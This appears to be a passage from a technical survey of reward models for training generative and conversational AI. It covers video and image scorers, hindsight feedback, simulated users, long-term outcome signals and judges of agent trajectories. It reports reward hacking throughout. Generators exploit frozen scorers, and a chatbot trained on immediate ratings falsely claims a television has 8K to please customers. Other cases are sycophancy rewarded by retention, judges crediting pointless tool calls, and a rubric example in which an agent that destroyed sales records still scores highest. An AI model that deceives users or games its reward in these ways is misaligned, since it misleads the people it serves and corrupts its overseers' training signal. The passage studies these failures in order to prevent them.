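VA-Judger's moderate accuracy was enough to make it a useful reward. Huang and colleagues used it to train LTX-2, a *diffusion* generator, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Twenty people then compared clips from three versions of the generator for 200 prompts. They chose the version trained with VA-Judger 62.3% of the time. They chose OmniNFT, a version trained on several separate automatic measures, 27.6% of the time, and the original LTX-2 10.1%.

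The results on DeSync are harder to interpret. DeSync automatically measures how far sound and picture drift apart, so lower is better. The original generator scored 0.43, the OmniNFT version 0.23 and the VA-Judger version 0.59. Huang and colleagues suspect that OmniNFT's score reflects reward hacking, because DeSync was part of its reward. That doesn't explain why their own VA-Judger version scored worse than the original. Either synchronization declined and viewers cared more about other things, or DeSync measures synchronization poorly.

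### What each reward does to images

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator, Janus-Pro, on different rewards and compared the faults that appeared. Janus-Pro produces an image one token at a time, as a language model produces text, so these results are closer to language model training than results from diffusion generators are.

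| Reward | What improved | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| HPS, a model of people's preferences between images | Preference and aesthetic scores | Oversaturated colors, and objects that fitted the prompt less well |
| An object detector | Detection of the requested objects | Plain scenes built around the objects, with less variety and realism |
| A model that judges whether the image fits the prompt | Its own score | Much the same as with the object detector |
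| HPS and the object detector | Both scores, moderately | Colors still oversaturated |

With each of these rewards, the generator also produced malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head. The scorers did not penalize these faults. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one well-formed image and one malformed one. HPS scored the well-formed image higher in 53% of pairs, and the object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs.

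The researchers then built ArtifactReward to score images for this fault. It prompts a vision-language model to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts and uses the probability of "no" as the reward. An automatic search refined the wording of the question using about 200 example images, and the model needed no further training. ArtifactReward scored the image without artifacts higher in 80% of pairs.

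The next table shows GPT-4o's ratings of images from the 7-billion-parameter generator, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reward used in training | Fits the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and the object detector | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| All three | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

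Training on HPS alone made images prettier and less realistic. But it raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45 for the 1-billion-parameter generator, which started from much worse images. Reward hacking therefore seems to do more damage when the generator's images are better to begin with.

### A video generator that stopped moving

In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained the diffusion generator Wan2.1 against a frozen scorer. The scorer saves computation by rating the generator's compressed, still noisy internal representation of a video instead of the finished frames. The researchers tracked the scorer's reward and several independent measures.

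| Training step | Reward | Videos with clear motion | Image quality | Consistency of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1% | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2% | 67.1 | 97.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8% | 64.2 | 97.6 |

The reward rose as the videos stopped moving. One of the independent measures rose with it, because a subject that doesn't move looks the same in every frame. The damage can also take other forms. In another run against a frozen scorer, motion hardly changed by step 500, but image quality fell by about eight points.

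The generator had begun producing videos unlike those in the scorer's training data. At the start, the scorer rated generated videos 0.12 higher than real ones on average, and by step 1,000 the gap was 0.24. A developer could watch for a widening gap without having anyone label the new videos.

This kind of failure can develop much faster in a diffusion generator than in a language model. The generator's representation is continuous, and training here passes gradients through the scorer into the generator, indicating exactly how to change the output to raise its score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a language model receives only the score of a finished text.

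### Three remedies

The standard precaution against reward hacking in language models is the KL penalty. Su and colleagues, citing earlier studies, state that penalties of this general kind delay reward hacking without preventing it. They tested a related safeguard, an *anchor* that keeps training the generator on real videos alongside the reward. Without it, videos blurred by step 15 and collapsed by step 100. The run in the table above had the anchor and declined more slowly, over 1,000 steps. In a longer anchored run, the anchor blocked most of the optimization, and the reward showed no clear upward trend over 2,500 steps.

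A KL penalty can't fully solve the problem. Under the optimal policy for a penalty weight $\beta$, an output whose reward is higher by $d$ becomes $e^{d/\beta}$ times likelier relative to the rest. Suppose 1% of a generator's images have malformed hands, and the scorer mistakenly rates them 0.5 above all the others. At the optimum, the share of malformed images is 60% if $\beta$ is 0.1, 11% if it is 0.2, and 2.7% if it is 0.5. A stronger penalty limits the damage, but it equally limits real improvements that have the same reward advantage.

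Combining rewards helps when one scorer penalizes faults that another misses. Using HPS and the object detector together improved on the original Janus-Pro in all three respects, according to GPT-4o's ratings. But Hong and colleagues still found garish colors and malformed objects, because neither scorer penalized them. ArtifactReward worked because the researchers had already identified the fault. People also preferred VA-Judger to OmniNFT, which suggests that adding up narrow measures works less well than learning from judgments of the whole clip.

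The third remedy is to keep retraining the scorer on the generator's latest outputs. In CORE, the scorer trains for ten steps before each generator step. If $\ell_+$ is its score for a good real video, $\ell_-$ for a poor real video and $\ell_g$ for a generated one, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\ell_+ - \ell_g) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(\ell_+ - \ell_-)$$

The first term alone would train the scorer only to distinguish real videos from generated ones, the same weakness as in SDiaReward's speech pairs. The second term trains it to distinguish good videos from bad ones even when both are real.

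Retraining the scorer was not enough by itself. In one run with a retrained scorer but without all of CORE's safeguards, the share of moving videos fell from 90% at step 300 to 19% at step 750. The generator was trained to reach a score of 0.9, but the scorer gave both real and generated videos about 0.55, so training kept pushing for higher scores even when generated videos scored the same as real ones. CORE instead uses the loss $\max(0,\ \ell_+ - \ell_g)$, which drops to zero once a generated video scores as high as the real video for the same prompt. It also pulls the generator's internal features toward those of that real video.

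Su and colleagues report that, with these changes, 86.7% of videos had clear motion and the average of six quality measures rose from 81.4 to 84.1. But in their appendix, the averages for two runs with the same objective and slightly different settings work out to 81.0 and 81.4, no better than the original generator. They also trained the generator for only 100 steps in each variant after a shared starting point, while the decline under the frozen scorer took 1,000. CORE avoided a collapse for those 100 steps, but a longer run might still end in one.

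## Rewarding an answer for what it leads to later

People can judge a picture or a voice on the spot, but the value of advice depends on what happens when someone acts on it. If a shopper rates a chatbot's advice before her new television arrives, her rating depends partly on whether she expects to like the television, and she bases that expectation mainly on what the chatbot told her. A policy trained on such ratings can therefore raise its reward either by giving better advice or by making people too optimistic about the advice they got.

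### Foresight and hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define two values that separate these effects. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind at the end of the conversation, $s$ the state of the world (such as which televisions have which features), and $U(s,z)$ the utility the user can expect if the world is in state $s$ and they act on $z$. The *foresight value* is the utility the user predicts:

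$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

where $b$ is what the user now believes about the world. The *hindsight value* replaces that belief with $P_W$, the predictions of a *world model*, which simulates outcomes without access to the conversation:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

$z$ affects what the user does in both the foresight and hindsight values. In the foresight value, it also affects what the user thinks will result from that action.

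In one test case, a customer needs an 8K television and wants the cheapest one, but only the chatbot has access to the televisions' features. The customer's utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a television without 8K. For buying an 8K television, it is the lowest price of any 8K television divided by the price paid.

| Choice | Price | Resolution | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K | 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77 |
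| B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 (counted as failing) |
| C | $1,438 | 8K | 1,438 / 1,438 = 1 |
| No purchase | – | – | 0 |

A chatbot trained on immediate feedback falsely claimed that television B had 8K resolution, and the customer chose it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C. Right after choosing B, the misled customer expects a utility of 1, the same as someone who heard the truth and chose C, but also believes they are paying $428 less. An immediate rating would therefore probably favor the false answer.

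Liang and colleagues built three settings of this kind: a shop, a restaurant guide and a course adviser. Llama 3.1 70B played the customers, simulated the outcomes and compared pairs of conversations, producing 11,000 comparisons per setting. It made these comparisons either right after the conversation or after the customer had learned whether the purchase met the requirement.

In the shop, reinforcement learning on immediate comparisons raised the satisfaction of Llama 2 7B's customers to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their true utility fell to −0.71. With simulated hindsight, utility rose to 0.18. With DPO, utility was −0.51 for immediate comparisons and 0.18 for simulated hindsight. Customers who buy nothing have a utility of 0, so even the chatbots trained with hindsight left customers only slightly better off than buying nothing.

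The researchers then had 200 people shop with the help of Llama 3 8B, trained with DPO in one of the two ways. Participants rated the service right after deciding, and buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
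| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before participants learned the outcome, their ratings barely distinguished a chatbot that misled people from one that helped them. The participants had an assigned requirement, weren't spending their own money, and saw chatbot replies written in advance. They also learned the outcome within minutes, so the study shows the value of knowing the result but not how people judge advice after living with it for months.

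### Do simulated outcomes have to be accurate?

Liang and colleagues argue that the world model can make mistakes, as long as they don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. The chatbot then has no incentive to distort the prediction, but it can still exploit mistakes it can't influence, because its advice affects which product the customer buys.

Suppose that no television with an unspecified resolution has 8K, but the world model wrongly reports 8K for 95% of them. Under the world model, steering the customer to B has an expected utility of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1, or 0.90. Steering the customer to C has an expected utility of only 0.72, because C is a poor deal whenever the cheaper B seems suitable. Training would therefore favor B, although the true utility is −1 for B and 1 for C. The policy learns to give bad advice even though the world model's errors are independent of the conversation.

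Moderate errors did little damage in the researchers' test. When the untrained Llama 2 7B replaced the 70B model as the world model, true utility after reinforcement learning was 0.12 instead of 0.18, still far above −0.71. But predicting whether a television has a listed feature is much easier than predicting how a career change will turn out. The researchers also expect better world models to make the feedback more reliable.

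Their theorem doesn't settle the question, because it covers only how far ahead the evaluator can see. If each later step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, and rewards lie in a range of width $\Delta$, then stopping after $N$ steps changes the estimated difference between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\Delta = 1$, the bound is 9 with no hindsight and about 0.1 with 43 steps of hindsight. A longer simulation reduces this error but not the error from simulating the wrong events.

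An accurate outcome can also omit facts needed to judge an answer. In another test case, two dishwashers had the adjustable racks a customer needed, one for $950 and one for $770. A chatbot trained with hindsight claimed that only the $950 model had them. The customer bought it, for a utility of 0.81, and hindsight would have confirmed that its racks were adjustable. The customer never learned that the cheaper model had them too, so the feedback couldn't penalize the false claim.

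### Averaging over possible futures

Advice can also pay off later in the same conversation. A clarifying question looks worse than a finished draft if a rater sees only that one response, even if it saves the user three rounds of corrections. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, score a response by simulating what might follow. They call the result the *multiturn-aware reward*:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(\cdot \mid h, m)}\big[R(h, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

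Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $m$ the response, $g$ the user's goal and $f$ a possible continuation. A *user simulator*, a language model that plays the user, writes the user's side of $f$. The score $R$ of a whole conversation is task success plus a judge model's rating of engagement, from 0 to 1, minus a penalty for length. For code and math, the penalty is 0.0005 per token, up to 1.

In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Plain Llama 3.1 8B wrote code at once and added steps nobody had requested, such as removing common words. The trained version first asked which options the user wanted. Suppose that immediate code leads to success in one of three simulated futures and a question leads to success in two:

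| First response | Task success | Engagement | Length penalty | Scores of the three futures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate code | 0, 0, 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 (1,200 tokens) | −0.2, −0.2, 0.8 | 0.13 |
| Question | 0, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 (800 tokens) | 0.4, 1.4, 1.4 | 1.07 |

In the real example, a judge of helpfulness preferred the immediate code, while the multiturn-aware reward strongly preferred the question.

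The averages take a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues used three futures of up to two turns each, with a user message and a response in every turn. Scoring one response can therefore take 12 more messages, and comparing two candidates can take 24.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B on three tasks, with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user. The table compares the original model, the same model with a prompt encouraging it to ask questions, and the model trained with DPO on fresh simulated conversations. Document scores measure overlap with a reference article.

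| Task | Original | Prompted to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a document | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code (tests passed, %) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Math (correct answers, %) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

The reported 18.5% average gain in task performance over the prompted model is relative, and the absolute gains are between 1.8 and 4 points. The larger reported gain, 46.3% in interactivity, is less informative because the training reward included a judge's rating of a very similar trait.

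In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. Some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given. In a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

Earlier methods had already moved beyond single responses. In 2024, Shani and colleagues extended RLHF to preferences between whole conversations, and REFUEL estimated the long-run value of a response from sampled continuations. Wu and colleagues classify both as methods that learn only from completed conversations and so find correlations instead of the effect of each response. That seems too harsh on REFUEL, since Wu and colleagues' own method also relies mainly on averaging over sampled continuations. Their main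 addition is a reward that combines the user's goal with the user's effort.

### Simulated moods and predicted replies

The simulated user can also supply the reward directly. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to comfort people in distress. The language model DeepSeek-V3 played users, each with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. It updated an emotion score between 0 and 100 after each reply, and the reward was the score at the end of the conversation divided by 100.

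With training, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. By default, though, DeepSeek-V3 simulated the users in both training and testing. The researchers call the reward verifiable, but it is a language model's judgment, with no independent check such as a test suite.

Training with a harsher simulated user, which accepted 33% of the assistant's approaches instead of 52%, produced a worse assistant, which scored 66.4 on the normal test. Even when tested with the harsher user, this assistant scored only 44.7, while the assistant trained with the milder user scored 59.6. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harsher user gave the assistant too little encouragement to discover what worked.

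During training, praise and expressions of empathy became much more common, while advice stayed rare. The researchers see this as a move from shallow solutions to real empathy. A reward for momentary mood would also produce this change, even if the advice were bad or missing. A person who has lost a job may feel better after such a conversation without being any closer to finding another.

Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, use the simulated user's replies as a lesson as well as a source of reward. Their assistant, CToM, writes a draft, predicts how the user will reply, and revises the draft up to three times if it predicts a complaint. The user sees only the last version. After the conversation, the simulator also replies to the discarded drafts, so every prediction has a target. For an actual reply $u$ of $|u|$ tokens to draft $d$, the prediction loss is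 essentially

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\frac{1}{|u|}\log \pi(u \mid h, d)$$

If the model gave the three tokens of a reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss is 1.5. This loss gives the model feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning provides one number per conversation. Training combines the two and adds a small penalty for the effort the user has to put into the conversation.

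| Training of Qwen3-8B | Math | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, no drafting loop | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
| Drafting loop, no prediction loss | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| Drafting loop and prediction loss (CToM) | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |

The prediction loss also reduced the number of user replies by 8% in coding and 17% in writing. Its gains over the drafting loop alone are small compared with their standard errors, but it also improved all three scores when the researchers removed the effort penalty. The math result depends on a simulated user that has access to the correct answer. A conversation counts as a success if any visible response contains that answer, so the assistant can try again after a mistake. A student who needs help with a problem usually can't tell the assistant that its answer is wrong.

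Encouraging CToM to ask more questions lowered its score on all three tasks. Zeng and colleagues have not yet tested it with human users.

### The choice of simulated user

With all these methods, the assistant may learn to satisfy a simulated user who doesn't behave like a real person. Developers usually prompt an ordinary assistant model to simulate the user. Wu and colleagues, for example, instructed GPT-4o-mini to start with vague requests, make occasional typos and mention personal preferences.

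Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of simulator matters. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant with the same judges and algorithm, changing only the simulator. Some simulators were a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model prompted to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat. The table gives each assistant's win rate against the untrained one on WildBench, and the judges' scores for its conversations with two simulators.

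| Simulator used in training | Win rate on WildBench | Score with basic role-player | Score with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Basic role-player | 55.4% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Role-player with varied personas | 61.3% | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.5 |

The assistant trained with the basic role-player gained 20 points when tested with that simulator, but in a study of writing tasks with 283 participants, people preferred its responses to the untrained assistant's only 50.6% of the time. They preferred the responses of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained assistant's 58.1% of the time, and to those of the assistant trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time.

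Increasing the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate on WildBench from 68.4% to 75.0%, while using a larger role-playing model brought no significant gain. This is probably because a larger fine-tuned model imitates people more closely, whereas a more capable assistant model writes more polished messages when role-playing. The choice of simulator made no clear difference on WildBench's math and coding tasks, where success depends less on following the user's wishes.

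Wu and colleagues used a role-playing simulator and still found a clear benefit for people. Their initial training conversations used responses from GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the Llama model they trained, so some of the improvement may have come from learning how GPT-4o responds. Their reward also included success on a specific task, which is harder to raise by exploiting a simulator's habits than a judge's general impression is.

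The fine-tuned simulator follows a method from Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*. They summarized what each user wanted in about 344,000 WildChat conversations, then trained Llama 3 8B to write the user's messages from the summary and the conversation so far. The model also learned when to end the conversation, which assistant models prompted to play the user rarely do. When the assistant in the conversation couldn't answer a quiz question and asked the user for help, GPT-4o dropped the user role and answered the question itself in about 60% of cases, compared with 6% for the trained simulator.

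With the trained simulator as the user, GPT-4o's success as an assistant on math and coding tasks fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. Part of the drop may be an artifact, because the simulator gave less of the information needed for the task than the prompted models did. It also often added requirements that weren't in the original task, such as a different function name, and an assistant that used the new name could fail a test written for the original one.

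More recent work tries to correct other weaknesses of user simulators. *MIMESIS* (2026) uses *ThoughtTrace*, the collection in which people noted their private reactions as they chatted, to train simulators that reason about an assistant's response before replying. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes simulators rewarded for seeming human. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) also rewards its simulator for this, using a discriminator, a model that distinguishes simulated conversations from real ones. If the discriminator was trained only once, the simulated conversations could become easier to distinguish from real ones, much as a video generator exploited a frozen scorer. Retraining the discriminator prevented this, though some gap to real users remained.

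A simulator can also represent too few kinds of people, even if it sounds human. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) warns that assistants trained with today's simulators work less well for underrepresented users.

Even a perfect imitation of chat users would leave out most of an answer's consequences, because chat logs end when the conversation does. They rarely record whether a business plan worked or a medicine helped.

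### Outcomes that arrive weeks later

A company can observe some later outcomes, such as whether a user returns next week or renews a subscription, but very few per user. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) proposes learning most of the behavior from quick feedback and using these slower outcomes only for a small remaining choice.

In their conversation experiment, the lower level is a language model that can follow different weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. Ratings of individual responses are enough to train it. The upper level chooses a weighting for each type of user, and it learns from the long-term outcomes by maximizing

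$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{p_i}\,r_i$$

For user $i$, $x_i$ is the information the system has about them, $a_i$ is the setting it tried, $r_i$ is the long-term outcome, and $p_i$ is the probability of the system choosing that setting. This is inverse propensity weighting again, but here the developer knows the probabilities because the system chose the settings.

Suppose a company randomly assigns each of 1,000 users a concise assistant with probability 0.8 or a detailed one with probability 0.2. Of the 800 who get the concise one, 480 renew, and of the 200 who get the detailed one, 130 renew. The formula estimates renewal at 480 / 0.8 / 1,000, or 60%, for a policy that is always concise, and 130 / 0.2 / 1,000, or 65%, for one that is always detailed. The difference is about 1.3 standard errors, so even choosing reliably between two settings would take more users.

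A statistical bound explains why quick feedback can help. Let $P$ be the developer's guess about good policies before seeing long-term outcomes, and $Q$ the distribution the developer ends up with. With $n$ long-term observations, the error in the estimated value of $Q$ is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

except with probability $\delta$. The closer the guess is to the best policy, the fewer observations are necessary. Rastogi and colleagues construct an example with 50 parameters, of which quick feedback determines 49. It needs about 98% fewer long-term observations, which could mean weeks of data instead of years. The saving depends on short-term and long-term success requiring nearly the same behavior. If quick feedback teaches flattery throughout, the upper level can only choose between kinds of flattery.

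The method came close to the best possible long-term reward in tests on food and video recommendations, and it beat fixed weightings in the conversation experiment. But the researchers simulated the long-term rewards in all three experiments. In the conversation experiment, the long-term reward was a language model's evaluation after five turns. The researchers list the lack of public data with real outcomes at several time scales as a limitation.

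Using retention to reward a single answer is much harder than using it to choose a setting. A subscriber might read 300 answers in a month and make one decision about renewal, which also depends on price, competing products and whether a project has ended. Suppose 80% of users renew, and one better answer raises that to 80.1%. Detecting the difference in a randomized experiment, with the usual 80% chance of success, would take about 2.5 million users in each group. If a new model improved every answer and raised renewal to 81%, about 25,000 per group would be enough. (Credit for the steps of a single agent task is a smaller version of this problem, since the developer can at least run the task again.)

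The policy may also change before the outcome arrives. Cursor's coding agent has a training cycle of about five hours, so it could go through 144 versions in a 30-day month. A renewal at the end of the month would reflect many versions, most of them no longer in use.

Recommender systems therefore tend to use a substitute for retention. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) defines the ideal objective as whether users return within a set period, then replaces it with rewards based on what they do soon after a recommendation. Each substitute needs evidence that the behavior it rewards causes people to return. Meta's analysis of hearts, for example, found only that users who gave more hearts were more likely to stay.

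Retention is a doubtful measure of wellbeing. A person may stop using an assistant because it solved their problem, or come back every night because it encourages a delusion. Measuring wellbeing directly would require asking people about their lives later, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models for users' wellbeing, acknowledges that longer-term outcomes are rarely measured and hard to turn into frequent training signals.

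There is very little evidence from real long-term outcomes. None of these methods has trained a language model on what happened to real people in the days or weeks after an answer. The human studies were short and tested finished models. Participants in Liang and colleagues' study took a median of about five minutes, and conversations in Wu and colleagues' study averaged 28 minutes. OpenAI did look at return visits when it chose a version of GPT-4o, and users reportedly returned more often to the sycophantic one.

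## Judging the full record of a long task

An AI agent usually finishes a computer task within minutes or hours, but the developer still needs a way to tell whether it succeeded. If no automatic check exists, the reward must come from a model that reads the *trajectory*, the full record of the agent's messages, its actions and their results.

Judging the full record of a long task is harder than choosing between two chat answers. Suppose an agent has to add speaker notes to every slide of a presentation. The record, or trajectory, may contain hundreds of clicks and screenshots. The agent may type a note on the wrong slide and later move it, which shouldn't count as a failure. It may say it has finished when two slides still lack notes. Even a perfect final screenshot can't show whether the saved file contains the notes.

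### Plan-RewardBench

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, test judges on 1,171 pairs of text-only trajectories, a collection they call Plan-RewardBench. Both trajectories in a pair have the same request and the same tools (programs the agent can call), and the judge picks the better one. There are four families of task:

- **Planning** (484 pairs): the agent has to combine several tool calls and keep to the user's constraints.
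- **Error recovery** (361 pairs): a tool fails or returns nothing, and the agent has to find a way around it.
- **Irrelevant or missing tools** (275 pairs): the agent should answer directly or admit that it can't do the task.
- **Safety** (51 pairs): the agent should refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

About 70% of the trajectories come from ordinary runs by several models and include natural successes and failures. The rest were damaged on purpose. Some changes follow fixed rules, such as dropping a budget limit. For others, a language model rewrites the agent's words in one of the best trajectories, for example to make the agent overlook a changed constraint, but leaves the tool calls and results unchanged.

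Judge models also supplied the labels by scoring each trajectory from 1 to 5. A separate check removed pairs when a direct comparison contradicted the scores. Two people then judged 291 of the pairs and agreed with each other well above chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This figure doesn't measure how often they agreed with the labels.

The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly by two scoring heads, a judge trained for the purpose (RRM-32B) and three general models. The overall average also includes three easier planning categories.

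| Model | Hard multi-turn planning | Error recovery | Irrelevant tools | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inf-ORM 70B (head) | 65.0 | 69.8 | 66.9 | 58.5 | 69.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (head) | 61.4 | 75.4 | 65.5 | 56.9 | 66.5 |
| RRM-32B | 62.1 | 67.2 | 61.2 | 60.3 | 66.5 |
| Qwen-Plus | 68.8 | 73.8 | 63.7 | 55.9 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.5 | 67.3 | 75.6 | 78.4 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5 | 45.8 | 69.4 | 69.7 | 84.8 | 68.5 |

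No kind of judge clearly wins, and the averages hide large differences. GPT-5 was the best judge of safety but did no better than guessing on hard multi-turn planning. (That category has only 73 pairs, so its scores have a margin of error of about 11 points either way.)

Some of the judges' mistakes would be harmful if their verdicts were used as a reward. Judges often preferred an agent that made pointless tool calls to one that just answered the question. They also gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged, and for completing a plan after the user had changed the request. A policy trained on such verdicts could raise its reward by taking actions that don't help the user.

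### Length in words and length in steps

Wang, Hu and colleagues report that accuracy is fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and drops sharply above 32,000, where several judges do worse than guessing. Judge models decline more steeply than scoring heads, probably because they read both trajectories at once while a head scores one at a time. Counting turns gives a different picture:

| Turns in the trajectory | Judge models | Scoring heads |
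|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2 | 56.8 |
| 6–15 | 62.5 | 58.0 |
| 16–20 | 71.8 | 64.8 |
| 21–30 | 64.2 | 57.8 |
| 31 or more | 65.8 | 52.0 |

Here the judge models do better on the longest tasks than on the shortest, while the scoring heads fall to near chance. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, warns against confusing the number of steps a task requires with the amount of text a model can read at once. The two results are compatible if judge models struggle mainly with the amount of text.

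Neither result is very firm, though. The longest single trajectory has under 30,000 tokens, so the group above 32,000 can only contain pairs whose combined length exceeds that, and there are probably few of them. The shortest group consists largely of tasks with irrelevant tools, so the table partly compares types of task as well as lengths.

### Three benchmarks with similar names

AgentRewardBench, Agent-RewardBench and Long-RewardBench are easy to confuse with one another and with Plan-RewardBench, but each tests something different.

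| Benchmark | What the judge sees | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench | A web agent's whole trajectory | Whether the agent succeeded, caused side effects or went in circles |
| Agent-RewardBench | A situation, usually with an image, and two responses to it | Which response is better at this one step |
| Long-RewardBench | A long text, a question and several answers | Which answer is better |

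AgentRewardBench is the closest to this section's problem. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 1,302 trajectories labeled by experts, who agreed with one another 89.3% of the time. No judge in the original tests exceeded 70% precision, so the experts considered at least 30% of the trajectories each judge passed to be failures. But the experts' labels depend on what counts as success. When Rosset and colleagues applied their own guidelines to 30 trajectories that the experts had passed, they rejected 8.

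*Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,136 pairs from web browsing, travel planning, driving and other settings. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose correctly 61.6% of the time. On safety, which includes pop-ups designed to mislead the agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly only 22.4% of the time. Both models date from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to how well current models judge. A judge could also do well on single steps and still miss that the whole task failed.

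Long-RewardBench has inputs of up to 128,000 tokens but no agent trajectories. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found in *LongRM* that four judge models, two of them with 70 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy once the text reached about 4,000 tokens. They also found that judges often broke the required output format or gave a verdict that contradicted their own explanation. Poor judgment alone can't explain the low accuracy, because one large model scored 0% on the longest reasoning tasks, far below chance.

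Their remedy is to have a strong model judge the answers using only the passages it needs, then put the irrelevant text back. This yields a long training example with a more reliable label. A second stage trains the judge to prefer explanations that match their verdicts. The training raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 31.3 to 43.9, above the 40.9 of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Guessing would score 37.5, however, so neither model was a dependable judge.

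### Longer reasoning before the verdict

Another approach is to let the judge think longer. In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a reasoning model write ten analyses of each comparison in a public dataset. For each comparison, they kept the longest analysis that reached the right verdict, and they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the analyses they kept. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts, which also shortened the reasoning.

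On RM-Bench, a test with subtle errors in chat answers, Think-RM ranked 75.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 68.3% for a scoring head trained on the same data. A majority vote over 16 short analyses did about as well as the scoring head. Most of the gain came from mathematics, where accuracy rose from 59.5% to 72.3%, while accuracy on code improved by less than one percentage point.

The trained policies benefited less. After correction for answer length, policies trained with either Think-RM or the short-reasoning judges beat a reference model about 32% of the time. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the easy training prompts, on which the judges were about equally accurate. They tested Think-RM only on conversations, and more thinking can't supply facts missing from a trajectory.

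### Rubrics, and how a total can hide a disaster

A rubric lets a judge check each criterion separately, but the total score can mislead. Suppose a user asks for a fix to a bug that leaves the last day out of monthly sales reports. Agent A fixes the bug but overwrites the real sales records with test data. Agent B fixes it less carefully but does no damage.

| Criterion | Points | Agent A | Agent B |
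|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the bug before changing the code | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Reports now include the last day | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Adds a test for the last day | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Leaves unrelated code unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves the sales records intact (critical) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Claims only test results that the record supports (critical) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 6 |

Training on the total would favor the agent that destroyed the data. A higher weight for intact records could reverse the order, but A would still collect points for the rest. A *gate* sets the reward to zero if any critical criterion fails:

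$$R = \Big(\prod_{j \in \text{critical}} c_j\Big)\,\frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

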